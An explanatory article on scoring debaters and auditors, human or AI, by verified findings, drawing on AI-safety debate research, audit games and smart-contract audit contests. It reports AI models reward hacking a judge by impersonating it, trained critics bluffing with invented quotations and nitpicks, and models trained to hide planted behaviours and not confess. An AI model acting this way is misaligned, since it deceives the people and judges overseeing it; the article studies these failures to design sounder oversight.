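# Scoring participants in adversarial debates and audits by their verified findings

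## What does it mean to score debaters and auditors by verified findings?

In adversarial debates and audits, participants earn rewards for exposing flaws in a piece of work, such as an answer to a question, a program or an AI model. The participants may be people or AI systems. These methods appear in research on AI oversight, in contests that search code for security holes, in bug bounties (standing offers to pay outsiders who report flaws in a company's software) and in the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, for automated bug-finding systems. Each needs a rule for scoring what participants report. Under one family of rules, somebody first checks the reported flaws, and each participant's score depends on the results.

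A finding here is a specific, checkable claim that a piece of work contains a flaw, such as "Anyone can call this withdrawal function twice and take the money twice." A claim like "this contract looks carelessly written" is too vague to count. If a check made after submission upholds the finding, it becomes a verified finding, and if the check rejects it, it is a false claim.

### Debates, audit games and audit contests

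In AI safety, debate means a contest between two AI systems before a judge who is weaker than they are. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed it in *AI safety via debate* for tasks too complicated for a person to judge unaided. Both systems see the same question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and the judge names a winner based on the whole exchange. Irving and colleagues instruct the judge to choose whichever system said the most useful true thing. Each system tries to maximise its chance of winning, so whatever one gains the other loses.

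The design is meant to expose mistakes too subtle for the judge to notice by giving an opponent a reason to point them out. If the opponent's criticism is itself mistaken, the first debater has a reason to point that out. Later versions vary the participants. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), the judge is either a human or a weaker model. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), one model writes an answer and a second, the critic, decides whether to agree or disagree with it. Researchers also use "debate" for a technique in which several models discuss a question in rounds and then take a majority vote, but that technique has no judge to rule on claims.

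An audit game starts with a flaw the organiser already knows about, usually because the organiser planted, or seeded, it. An auditor receives the work without being told what is wrong, searches it, and reports any findings. The organiser then compares the report with the known flaw.

In an audit contest, many people search the same code for bugs at once. Zellic, a security firm that runs such contests, says that anyone can submit bugs during a fixed window, and everyone who submits a valid one then shares a fixed prize pool. The code is typically a set of smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that hold and move money, where a theft is often instant and irreversible. Contests on Code4rena, the platform that Zellic bought, lasted one to three weeks and drew more than 100 researchers on average. AMBCrypto's *Immunefi takes over Code4rena's 'wardens'* reports that Code4rena announced in 2026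 that it would shut down, and that Immunefi, another security company, is taking on its clients and researchers. Code4rena's published rules remain a good example because they cover nearly every step between a report and a payment.

These settings have the same four roles, though one participant may hold several and a role may be unfilled. The author is the participant whose answer, code or model is being examined. A finder reports flaws in that work. A challenger tries to show that a finder's claim is false, and a judge rules on the claim, sometimes wrongly.

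| Role | Debate | Audit game | Audit contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | Each debater, for its own answer | Whoever built the model or code under audit | The developers who put their code up for search |
| Finder | Each debater, against the other's answer | The auditor | The contestants |
| Challenger | The debater who rebuts a criticism | Often nobody | The developers, or a rival contestant |
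| Judge | A human or a weaker AI model | Whoever compares the report with the planted flaw | The platform's judge |

### The path of one finding

Suppose a contestant reading a lending application's code sees that the withdrawal function sends money before it updates the customer's balance. An attacker could call the function again before the update and collect twice.

She writes this up as a submission. Code4rena put the burden of proof on finders, who had to give the flaw's location, its likely impact and the steps to reproduce it. For serious flaws in contracts of this kind, it normally also required a coded proof, a small test that runs inside the project's own test suite and carries out the theft. Contestants with a strong enough record could leave the test out. Finders could edit a report for only two hours after submitting it.

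The developers may dispute the claim, for example by replying that only a trusted administrator can call the function and that the contest's rules assume administrators behave. At Code4rena, the developers could comment while the judge was still working, and after the preliminary rulings they and certified contestants had 48 hours to object. Immunefi also opens its dispute window only after it has confirmed severity and duplicates. So in practice disputes overlap with checking, and the objection is often to a provisional ruling.

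The judge can easily check a case like this one by running the test and seeing whether the money leaves twice. But a report had to do somewhat more than describe a real flaw to be "valid" under Code4rena's *Judging criteria*. It could still earn nothing, for instance because it clearly inflated the severity or because its proof did not hold up.

The next step is to grade each finding by severity. Code4rena used "high" for flaws that could let someone steal or lose assets, "medium" for flaws that threatened how the application worked or could leak value under stated assumptions, and "low" for most of the rest. The double withdrawal is high. If the same mistake let an attacker take only a rounding error each time, it would be low.

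Two other contestants have reported something similar. One describes the same theft, while the other noticed only that the application's books stop balancing after a repeated withdrawal. The judge has to decide whether these are duplicates, meaning reports of the same underlying flaw. Code4rena asked whether a reasonable fix to the root cause would stop every reported exploit. Here it would, so the three reports form one group and share one award, though the contestant who missed the theft may get only partial credit. The finder's score can be computed only after this decision. It depends on the severity of the flaw, her share of the award and whatever she loses for other claims that failed.

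### Precision and recall

Two numbers describe how well a finder did over a whole piece of work. Precision is the share of reported flaws that are real. Recall is the share of real flaws that the finder reported.

Suppose a program has ten real flaws, and two participants, Ana and Ben, look for them. Ana submits eight claims, six of which identify real, distinct flaws. Her precision is 6/8, or 75%, and her recall is 6/10, or 60%. Ben submits forty claims, nine of which identify real, distinct flaws. His precision is 9/40, or 22.5%, and his recall is 9/10, or 90%. Ben found more of the flaws, but someone has to read and reject his 31 false claims, compared with two from Ana.

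Precision can be measured by checking the submitted claims, but recall also requires the total number of real flaws, which nobody knows for live code. Organisers therefore plant flaws or use old code whose flaws an earlier audit has listed. EVMBench, which OpenAI, Paradigm and OtterSec made to test AI auditors, uses 120 flaws from 40 past Code4rena contests. In *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026) ran 26 combinations of model and supporting software on it in February and March 2026, and the best had a recall of 47.5%. They point out that such benchmarks, including their own, do not penalise false positives, and they suspect that AI auditors are further from practical use than the scores suggest. Ben would beat Ana on such a test even if he had submitted four thousand claims.

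### A judge's impression and a later check

In the basic form of debate, the judge scores the debaters on the strength of the exchange, and nobody checks their claims afterward. In an example from Irving and colleagues, Alice and Bob advise someone on a holiday, with Alice proposing Alaska and Bob proposing Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped before Alice's objection would probably have picked Bali, unaware of any passport problem, but would have picked Alaska right after it. If debaters are scored by verified findings, a call to the passport office can settle Alice's objection. If the office confirms that the passport can arrive in time, her claim is false, however persuasive it sounded.

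Irving and colleagues address this by letting the debate run until one side has nothing left to say that it thinks could change the judge's mind. If both debaters are strong, the judge's final impression should then be correct. The argument rests on their central claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, and they treat whether this holds in any given setting as an empirical question.

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) stresses that a debater gains from exposing a flaw only if the judge recognises it as one. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, human judges' accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3% under a weighted vote, the best of the arrangements that pooled several judges. Weaker AI judges got no comparable benefit in most settings, and debate sometimes made them less accurate. Even the improved human groups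 were wrong about a third of the time, so a reward based on such verdicts will quite often go to the wrong debater. This is a greater worry for automated training, where the judge would be a model.

A later check removes the dependence on impressions, but somebody must be able to settle the claim another way, by running the test, consulting the list of planted flaws or waiting for events. Irving and colleagues designed debate for questions on which people often can't do any of these things, so experimenters tend to start from questions with known answers. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, for example, stays with verifiable domains and examines whether a weak judge learns more about an answer's correctness from a debate than from the answer alone or from a single adviser.

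### An audit game with one planted flaw

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built an audit game in which the auditor examines a language model with a hidden behaviour. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model, to play a fictitious assistant with one of 14 concerning behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a secret geopolitical loyalty. They instilled each behaviour with either example conversations or documents describing it, and used one of two methods to train the model not to confess. This gave four versions of each behaviour, for a total of 56 models.

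The auditor was also an AI, an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned a target model at length, then narrowed its suspicions to ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. Another model compared the guesses with the planted behaviour, and the audit succeeded if any of the ten matched. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 audits of each model with each set of tools. The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone. The most useful extra tool, in which a helper model wrote many varied passages for the target to continue, raised the rate to 58.0%. The least useful, which altered the target's internal activations to try to make it more honest, lowered the rate to 22.3%.

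This is about as easy as scoring problems get. There is one target, the organiser knows what it is, and the result is pass or fail. But the scoring rule still involves some decisions. An agent can make nine wrong guesses without penalty as long as the tenth is right, so it can pass with a precision of 10%. It gets no credit for finding a real oddity that nobody planted. And every behaviour counts the same, although some are much harder to identify than others. With ordinary chat, the agent identified a behaviour concerning animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits, but a habit of deferring to users in only 17 of 64. These decisions don't matter much for comparing tools, which was the aim of Sheshadri and colleagues, but they matter a good deal once the score is used as somebody's pay or an AI system's training signal, and once several participants are looking for many flaws of unequal weight.

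### Four choices

Any scheme for that harder case has to specify how much severity counts. In an audit contest on the code of the Ethereum blockchain, the Ethereum Foundation gave 30 points for a critical finding, 10 for a high one, 5 for a medium and 2 for a low. Suppose Ben missed only one of the ten flaws, a critical one that Ana caught, and the other nine were low. Before any deductions or sharing, Ana has 40 points for six flaws and Ben has 18 for nine.

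The penalty for false claims can reverse a ranking just as easily. If every real finding earns ten points and false claims carry no penalty, Ben leads Ana 90 to 60. If each false claim loses two points, Ana leads 56 to 28. The lead changes at a penalty of just over one point. Some platforms penalize false claims less directly. Immunefi takes a fee for every report, and Code4rena counted inadequate reports against a contestant's standing on the platform.

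Ana and Ben both found five of the low-severity flaws. A scheme can give each of them full points for these, split the points, or give them only to whoever was first. Giving full points encourages participants to look where everyone else is looking. Splitting rewards those who find flaws where few others look, but a careful report on an obvious and dangerous flaw may earn very little if sixty people report it.

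The last choice is how to reward opponents, the people or models who try to refute findings. In a two-sided debate, the scoring rule already rewards them, since a debater who refutes a criticism improves its own chance of winning. The audit game of Sheshadri and colleagues has no opponents. In a contest with a fixed prize pool, a contestant who gets a rival's finding rejected leaves more money for the remaining finders, and the gain is the same whether the finding was true or false.

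## Why not simply reward whoever wins the debate?

The simplest method, which Irving and colleagues proposed, is to reward debaters according to the verdict. If a win is worth +1 and a loss −1, the two rewards always sum to zero. Nobody scores the individual claims, so a debater can earn the full reward with one decisive true point or with five false ones that the judge believes.

### The case for paying by the verdict

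Rewarding the winner requires no answer key, so researchers can in principle use it to train models on questions whose answers nobody knows. These are the questions where people most need help overseeing AI. Scoring by verified findings gives up some of this advantage.

The argument that the judge's choice will track the truth assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If Alice gives a false answer, Bob earns more by exposing it than by letting it pass. If the assumption holds, he will succeed, so Alice will lose and training will steer her away from false answers. At a Nash equilibrium, where neither debater could do better by changing strategy alone, both would then tell the truth as convincingly as they can. The rules don't assign sides, so both debaters may give the same answer and neither has to lie.

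Irving and colleagues use a counting problem to show how this could work with a judge far weaker than the debaters. Say the question is how many prime numbers there are below a million. The right answer is 78,498, but Alice says 78,499. She must also say how many lie in each half of the range, and the judge checks that the two counts add up to her total. If her total is wrong, at least one of those counts is wrong too, and Bob says which. She splits that half again, and after about twenty rounds they are arguing about a single number. The judge tests whether it is prime, which is easy, and Alice loses.

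With enough rounds, perfectly played debates can settle any problem in PSPACE, which is roughly everything a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who can only check a single submitted answer can settle only problems in NP, a class most computer scientists believe is much smaller. Irving and colleagues offer this as an analogy and don't expect trained models to get near the limit.

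They also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge, an image classifier, named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time when shown six random pixels. In the debate version, an honest player and a liar each committed to a digit and then took turns revealing pixels, three each. The honest player won 88.9% of the time. With four pixels in total, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. Both players chose their moves by searching ahead through possible games, so this was close to ideal play against a fixed judge. The players could choose misleading pixels but couldn't fake any. In both the prime example and the digit game, the win-based reward gets its accuracy from the reliable information the judge ends up with.

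Irving and colleagues considered rewarding debaters directly for honesty, but saw that this could lead to collusion. Nobody has a definition of honesty that a training program could apply in advance, so if both debaters were rewarded whenever both seemed honest, they could agree on false statements that sound consistent. Making one debater's gain the other's loss gives each a reason to break such an agreement.

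### Where the argument can fail

Bob wins the prime argument because he can work out which half is wrong. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes how a dishonest debater can exploit an opponent who has no such method by making an obfuscated argument, in which the error could be in any of many steps and the opponent can only guess which. Faced with such an argument, Bob may be quite sure the conclusion is false and still lose, because he can't point the judge to the faulty step. Scoring by findings doesn't solve this, since a finder who can't locate a flaw has nothing specific to submit.

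A second weakness is that debaters may tell small lies in support of a good case. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) recounts that in the original proposal, the judge automatically votes against any debater caught in a lie. Under that rule, the best debaters should never lie if lies really are easier to refute than truths. The study relaxed the rule for its own debates. Without the rule, a debater who is already winning loses little by adding a few false points, and one who is losing might gain a good deal.

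Irving and colleagues noticed that when only winning counts, a debater who expects to lose has a reason to gamble, whether on a subtle argument that might turn out to matter or on a lie. A player who is behind in the board game Go starts risky fights for the same reason, since losing by fifty points is no worse than losing by one. They suggest a graded score, in which the judge awards Alice any number *a* between −1 and 1 and Bob gets −*a*. Alice then has a reason to avoid gambles that lower her expected score, even when she is behind.

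The original paper also sketches a version in which each pair of statements comes from a new pair of debaters and the judge picks a winner each time. This is the closest the paper comes to scoring claims one at a time. Later debaters would have no motive to defend earlier debaters' mistakes. But the judge may find single statements much harder to assess than a whole debate, just as an amateur can count up who won a game of Go without knowing which moves were errors. This objection is much weaker where the judge can run a test instead of relying on its own understanding.

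### Training against a weaker judge

For several years there was little evidence on how these incentives work in training. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported an early positive result on questions about a text, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* puts the gain in judge accuracy at about 4%. The debaters had to argue for a wrong answer half the time, so the experiment couldn't show whether debate teaches a model to give better answers.

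In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested rewarding the winner of a debate to see whether a critic could prevent reward hacking. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), one model produces answers, another grades them, and training makes highly graded answers more likely. Reward hacking occurs when the first model learns to exploit the grader's mistakes instead of doing the task better.

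The model in training was of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that the team kept frozen, so it learned nothing during the experiment. The two were about equally good at the competition-style mathematics problems at the start, but the trained model soon became better.

In the debate version, the model first acts as the author and writes a solution. It then acts as the critic, seeing the problem and the solution but none of the author's private reasoning, and writes a short critique. The judge reads both and decides whether the author's final answer is correct. The team sampled eight verdicts for each exchange. If a share *r* of the verdicts favours the author, the author earns *r* and the critic earns 1 − *r*, so six favourable verdicts give the author 0.75 and the critic 0.25. These rewards sum to one, whereas those of Irving and colleagues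 sum to zero, but the difference doesn't affect the incentives.

The team had an answer key but used it only for measurement. It compared debate with a version that had no critic and with one that rewarded the author for matching the key. The ‌second version served as a rough upper limit.

| What the author's reward depended on | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge's verdict, no critic | 72.6% |
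| Judge's verdict after a critique | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The critic recovered (74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6), or about 45%, of the gap. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that two percentage points is a modest gain. They care more about what happened after accuracy peaked. Without a critic, the author's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, but with one, accuracy stayed near its peak through many more training steps. This matters because nobody would know when to stop training on a real task without an answer key.

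To see whether the judge was being fooled, they tracked the Matthews correlation coefficient between its verdicts and the truth. This number is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts have no connection with the truth. If TP and TN are the numbers of correct answers accepted and wrong answers rejected, and FP and FN are the numbers of wrong answers accepted and correct answers rejected, it equals

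(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

Suppose 70 of 100 answers are correct, and the judge accepts 65 of those along with 25 of the 30 wrong ones. The judge is right 70% of the time, the same as a judge who accepts everything, and the coefficient is only about 0.15. In the experiment, the coefficient fell steadily without a critic and held up much longer with one.

Without a critic, the author's hacking was fairly crude. It learned to insert commentary impersonating the judge or an imaginary critic, and by 30% of the way through training it did so in about 90% of its solutions. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. In the debate version, the author didn't develop these habits, though it still took mathematical shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

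Kenton and colleagues pooled four debate runs and three without a critic, but had only one run with the answer key. They estimated a 99.9% chance that debate had the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because they treated repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. Debate training was also slower to reach its peak.

### What the critic learned

The critic's standard instructions told it to be an "Honest Broker", confirming correct solutions and raising only flaws that changed the answer. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was right, but by late training it rarely did. It raised some good objections about skipped steps or unjustified claims, but it also learned to nitpick the wording of the problem, for instance by asking whether a number should be real or complex. Kenton and colleagues tried another prompt that simply asked for the strongest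 evidence against the solution, and the critic ended up behaving the same way.

The reward explains most of this. Suppose the solution is correct and all eight verdicts would favour the author. A critic that confirms the solution earns nothing. If it instead changes two verdicts with a quibble about real and complex numbers, it earns 0.25 and the author loses 0.25 for a correct answer. The critic therefore gains nothing by conceding, whatever its instructions are. Averaging the votes discourages desperate gambles, but it probably encourages quibbles, which seldom won a majority and would usually have earned nothing if only the majority counted.

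When the team weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its responses to fewer than fifty words, the critic came to rely mostly on bluffing, and the judge was easily swayed. The critic made up quotations from the author's solution, falsely claimed that the author had misread the question, and put its accusations in bold and capital letters. Its valid objections were mostly about copying mistakes.

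Letting the author reply helped the weakened judge, whose accuracy after a critique and a rebuttal nearly matched the normal judge's after a critique alone. However, the author also adopted the capital letters and the accusatory tone. In preliminary tests, a rebuttal did not help the normal judge.

In early experiments without a length limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because even the normal judge favoured verbose arguments. The team then imposed limits of 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty for going over. The limits kept the game balanced, but they also stop a critic from explaining a subtle error properly. Kenton and colleagues think that a critic will learn to hack the judge unless the designers restrict the critic.

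In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post accompanying the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton argue that a dishonest critic matters less than one might think, because after training they keep only the author's first answer and discard the critiques. They compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues as hard as possible whether or not the client is guilty, and they consider debate to be working correctly even if the critic lies, as long as the author's answers are right. One of the paper's results fits this view. When the team told both the author and the critic to mislead a weakened judge, the critic invented arithmetic errors and training did not stop this, but the author stopped following its instruction to answer wrongly and became about as accurate as usual.

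This defence is reasonable for training an author, but not for an audit, where the client is paying for the critiques and somebody has to read every bluff. Even for training, Brown-Cohen and Kenton list hacking by the critic among the main drawbacks of their method, partly because the word limits may suppress criticism that would have caught a subtle mistake.

Another team ran a similar experiment at about the same time, with a Qwen3-30B model as the debater. Kenton and colleagues report that the author's accuracy rose there too, but that the critic exploited the judge with spurious critiques and reward hacking got worse. They suspect the results differed because the other team's model could already solve most of its easier problems and had its private reasoning capped at 768 tokens, or roughly a page of text. This is plausible, but nobody has isolated the cause. Both experiments show that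 an author can improve while its critic learns to mislead.

### Two ways to reward the critic with the truth

To test whether the critic was bluffing because it couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones, Kenton and colleagues froze the author and trained only the critic, this time with the answer key. They did this in two ways.

In the first, B-judge, the critic says whether the solution is correct and earns a reward if its answer matches the answer key, with no judge involved. In the second, B-convince, the critic earns a reward if it leads the frozen judge to the correct verdict, so it must defend the author when the author is right and refute the author otherwise.

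Under B-judge, the critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well, including on problems it hadn't trained on. Under B-convince, it improved only slowly. So the model could tell good solutions from bad ones, and much of the difficulty was in convincing the judge of a correct verdict. The judge may have been too inconsistent for the critic to learn from, or may have changed its initial judgment too rarely. Kenton and colleagues didn't establish which, and they warn that the two sets of rewards are not directly comparable.

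The comparison suggests that rewarding a critic for persuading the judge can waste knowledge the critic already has. The critic may be right and get nothing because the judge won't change its verdict. Rewarding the critic according to a check would remove that obstacle. But B-judge still falls short of scoring by verified findings, because the answer key covers only the final answer. If the solution goes wrong at step 7 and the critic blames step 4, the critic still gets full marks for saying that the answer is wrong. A critic who correctly says that step 4 is unjustified gets nothing if the final answer happens to be right.

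### When a critic helps a weak judge

Experiments without training give a better idea of when to base rewards on a verdict. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* compares debate with consultancy, in which the model that wrote the answer argues for it and no critic replies. It uses five pairs of models, with critics that were not trained to win, on programming problems and on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles.

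The measure is macro-F1. F1 combines precision and recall into one number, and macro-F1 averages the judge's F1 on correct answers with its F1 on incorrect ones, so a judge can't score well by accepting everything. The last two columns below show how often the judge did its own checking in a reviewed set of correct verdicts.

| Debater and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 from debate, in points | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
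|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The first gain shrank to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt, and the last two changes are indistinguishable from zero. In the three pairs where debate helped, the critic classified answers better than the judge did alone, and the judge treated the critic's objection as something to check. In the other two pairs, the critic had no real advantage, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's claims as if they were testimony. The study had only five pairs, and both conditions failed in the same two pairs, so its results can't show which condition matters more.

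Where debate helped, it did so mostly by stopping the judge from accepting wrong answers, and nearly all of the gain came from the critic's opening statement. The critics in this study were untrained, and their mistakes were mostly failures to object. Kenton and colleagues saw almost the opposite after training, when the critic hardly ever agreed. Rewarding the untrained critics for winning would push them towards objecting to everything.

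In an earlier study, two of the same researchers, Elasky and Nakasako, found that debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions. In one coding setup, two debaters each offered a solution, and the judge was free to reject both. When both solutions were wrong, the judge reached the right verdict 62% of the time under consultancy but only 11% under debate. Elasky and Nakasako think the judge saw two confident debaters answering each other's objections and concluded that one of them must be right. In such cases, a reward based on the verdict would usually go to a debater with a wrong answer.

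After further experiments, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, describe the pattern as a threshold, with debate improving on consultancy once the judge is capable enough. This helps explain the mixed record, but it is awkward for the win-based reward, which is meant to supervise models more capable than the judge.

Researchers also disagree about whether the critic needs training. Kenton and colleagues cite an experiment that imitated training by sampling many attempts and keeping those that scored best. Adding a critic improved the author's accuracy, but optimising the critic as well added little. But in their own preliminary runs, frozen critics did no better than having no critic, and they conclude that the critic has to learn alongside the author. If an untrained critic is enough, designers could avoid much of the nitpicking and bluffing by never rewarding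 the critic for winning.

### What scoring each claim could repair

A win-based reward gives critics credit for winning votes, even with objections they think are probably wrong. Suppose a critic has an objection that would turn two of the judge's eight votes, but it thinks the objection has only a 5% chance of being right. Under the rule of Kenton and colleagues, the critic gains 0.25 by raising it. Now suppose that a later check determines the score instead, and the critic gains one point for a real flaw and loses a quarter of a point for a false claim. The expected gain is 0.05 × 1 − 0.95 × 0.25, or about −0.19, so the critic does better to stay quiet. An invented quotation has an even lower expected score, because anyone can compare it with the original text.

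Rewarding verified findings would also help a critic who is right but can't persuade a stubborn judge, because its reward would no longer depend on persuading the judge. It would also give a finder a reason to keep looking after the first fatal flaw. One such flaw is enough to win a debate, so finding a second earns nothing, but a client who wants secure code needs to know about both.

Scoring by verified findings depends on a check that deserves more trust than the judge's impression. If another language model checks a critique by reading it and deciding whether it sounds right, the critic can learn to fool that model too. Errors in verification also change the incentives, which needs separate treatment.

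A trustworthy check may also make critics unnecessary. Kenton and colleagues point out that if researchers had reliable answers, they would train on them, and in their experiment the answer key did beat debate. This seems right for competition mathematics. The case for scoring claims is strongest where a check can confirm a particular flaw but can't certify the whole work. For example, a test that steals money from a smart contract proves that the contract has a hole, but no comparable test proves that it has none. A client can therefore pay finders on solid evidence but has no answer key for deciding what to pay the author, whose score would still depend on how hard the finders had looked.

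Many of the tasks that Kenton and colleagues ultimately care about, such as open-ended research and questions of value, offer few checks of even this limited kind. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* suggests that debate could break a vague judgment into smaller claims that a judge can assess more reliably, but its experiments don't test this. Until somebody shows that this works, debaters on such tasks can be rewarded for winning but not for verified findings, and a reward for winning is subject to all the judge's weaknesses.

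## How is a finding verified, and what do mistakes in verification do to the incentives?

Organisers have five main ways to decide whether a claimed flaw is real. They differ in who does the work and which mistakes they tend to produce.

| Method | Main cost | How a false claim gets through | How a true claim fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducible demonstration, such as an input that crashes the program | The finder's time | The demonstration is itself faulty | The flaw is real but hard to trigger |
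| Reference answer | Compiling the list in advance | The list is wrong | The flaw isn't on the list |
| Expert ruling with appeals | Skilled labour | A persuasive report misleads the judge | The judge misunderstands it or sets a high bar |
| Seeded flaws | Designing realistic flaws | Rarely, if the match is clear | Nobody planted it |
| Survival of a challenge | The challengers' time | The challengers share a blind spot | A mistaken objection prevails |

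### Demonstrations, reference answers and expert rulings

When a finding is verified by demonstration, the finder does most of the work. In DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a team proved a flaw by submitting an input that made the program crash or otherwise misbehave (Zhang, Park and colleagues, *SoK*, 2026). Organisers can rerun such an input with little effort, and the result doesn't depend on how well the team argues.

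Demonstrations occasionally confirm false claims. *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a test program that seemed to show a leak in wolfSSL, a cryptographic library, but had actually detected one of its own calculations.

The more common problem is probably that a finder can't demonstrate a real flaw. Peng and colleagues gave AI agents the code from 22 real thefts. The best agent identified the flaw in 13 of the 20 cases that could be graded. But when five agents had six hours per case to carry out a profitable theft, all 110 attempts failed. If only a working theft counted, these agents would have earned nothing for flaws they could describe correctly. They ran on models from early 2026, so newer ones may do better. The AI Cyber Challenge had a similar problem in its semifinal, where a team got credit for repairing a flaw only if it also supplied its own input that triggered the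 flaw. This hurt systems that were good at repairing code but poor at finding flaws, and the organisers changed the rule for the final.

Comparing reports with a reference answer takes little effort and can be quite accurate. Peng and colleagues tested three AI judges on reports derived from EVMBench's reference list. All three judges accepted all 120 reports that still described the right flaw. The oldest judge also accepted three of 120 reports altered to describe the wrong flaw, and the other two accepted one each. When the wrong reports included a sentence claiming that they matched the reference, the oldest judge accepted four and the others one each.

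But the reference may be wrong. OpenZeppelin (2026), a security firm, reviewed part of EVMBench and concluded that four of its high-severity flaws can't be exploited. One supposedly lets an attacker drain a deposit by pushing a subtraction below zero, but the compiler version in use cancels any transaction in which that happens. An auditor therefore scores a point for repeating the mistake and nothing for seeing that the code is safe. OpenZeppelin is developing its own AI security tools, so it isn't neutral, but anyone can check its argument about the compiler.

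Experts can judge flaws that no test captures. Under Code4rena's *Awarding process*, the judge ultimately decided validity and severity, and rulings became final once the 48-hour period for objections ended. Code4rena also accepted that a judge's standards would rise with the quality of the submitted reports, so a finder couldn't be sure that a true but modest finding would pass.

Appeals can also show how often a check rejects good work. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) notes that rule-based checkers for mathematics often reject correct answers because their matching rules are too rigid, whereas language-model judges tend to accept wrong ones. The study uses a small language model to recheck the answers that a fast rule-based checker rejects, and estimates from the results how often the checker rejects correct answers.

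### How errors change the decision to submit

Suppose an accepted claim earns R points and a rejected one costs C. The check accepts a false claim with probability α and rejects a true one with probability β. If a finder thinks her claim has probability p of being true, the chance that the check accepts it is

A = p(1 − β) + (1 − p)α = α + p(1 − α − β).

Her expected score is AR − (1 − A)C, which is positive when A is greater than C/(R + C). Solving for p gives the reporting threshold, the probability above which she gains by submitting:

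p* = [(1 − α)C − αR] / [(1 − α − β)(R + C)].

This assumes that α + β is less than 1, so that true claims are more likely than false ones to pass the check. With a perfect check, the threshold is C/(R + C). The table gives some values for R = 1.

| Errors in the check | C = 0.25 | C = 1 | C = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 50% | 75% |
| α = 0.1, β = 0.1 | 12.5% | 50% | 81% |
| α = 0.3, β = 0.1 | Submit anything | 33% | 75% |
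| α = 0, β = 0.3 | 29% | 71% | Submit nothing |

If α, the chance that the check accepts a false claim, is greater than C/(R + C), a finder gains on average by submitting claims it knows are false. Here R is the reward for an accepted claim and C is the penalty for a rejected one. Suppose α = 0.3, R = 1 and C = 0.25. Out of 100 invented claims, the check accepts about 30, which earn 30 points, and rejects about 70, which lose 17.5. The finder gains 12.5 points without looking at the code. To make this unprofitable, C must exceed αR/(1 − α), which is 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43.

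A penalty of 0.44 deters finders from submitting claims they have simply made up, but it deters little else, since submitting a claim with a 5% chance of being true would still raise a finder's expected score. If β is 0.1 and the organiser wants finders to submit only claims they think are more likely true than not, the penalty C has to be 1.5. With a perfect check, a penalty of 1 would be enough.

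With a higher penalty, honest finders lose more when their findings are wrongly rejected. Once β exceeds R/(R + C), even a finder who is certain of her claim is better off staying quiet. This explains the bottom right cell of the table, where a true finding has a 70% chance of earning one point and a 30% chance of losing three.

The formula also uses the same α for every false claim, but a finder who learns which kinds get through will submit those. If one kind of bluff succeeds 95% of the time, the penalty has to exceed 19 points to deter it, even if the check rejects most other false claims. Organisers who measure α on a random set of mistakes will therefore tend to set the penalty too low.

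### Judges that agree too easily

Language models are cheap judges, but their α can be very high. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) asked 14 models to judge feedback on 366 faulty Python programs written by school students. Human experts had spent about 200 hours labelling such feedback, so the models' verdicts could be checked. Most of the models accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. That puts their α above 0.75, so with R = 1, C must exceed 3 to stop invented claims from raising a participant's expected score. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge that accepted nearly everything looked accurate overall.

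Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the largest share of invalid feedback, 53.5%, but accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and marking school exercises differs from auditing code, so an organiser would need to measure the errors of the judge it plans to use.

Adding more judges doesn't necessarily help. In the same study, a majority vote of all 14 judges rejected only 19.2% of the invalid feedback. When any four judges could veto an item, the panel rejected 30.9% of the invalid feedback and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. This lowers the minimum penalty from about 4.2 to 2.2, which is still high.

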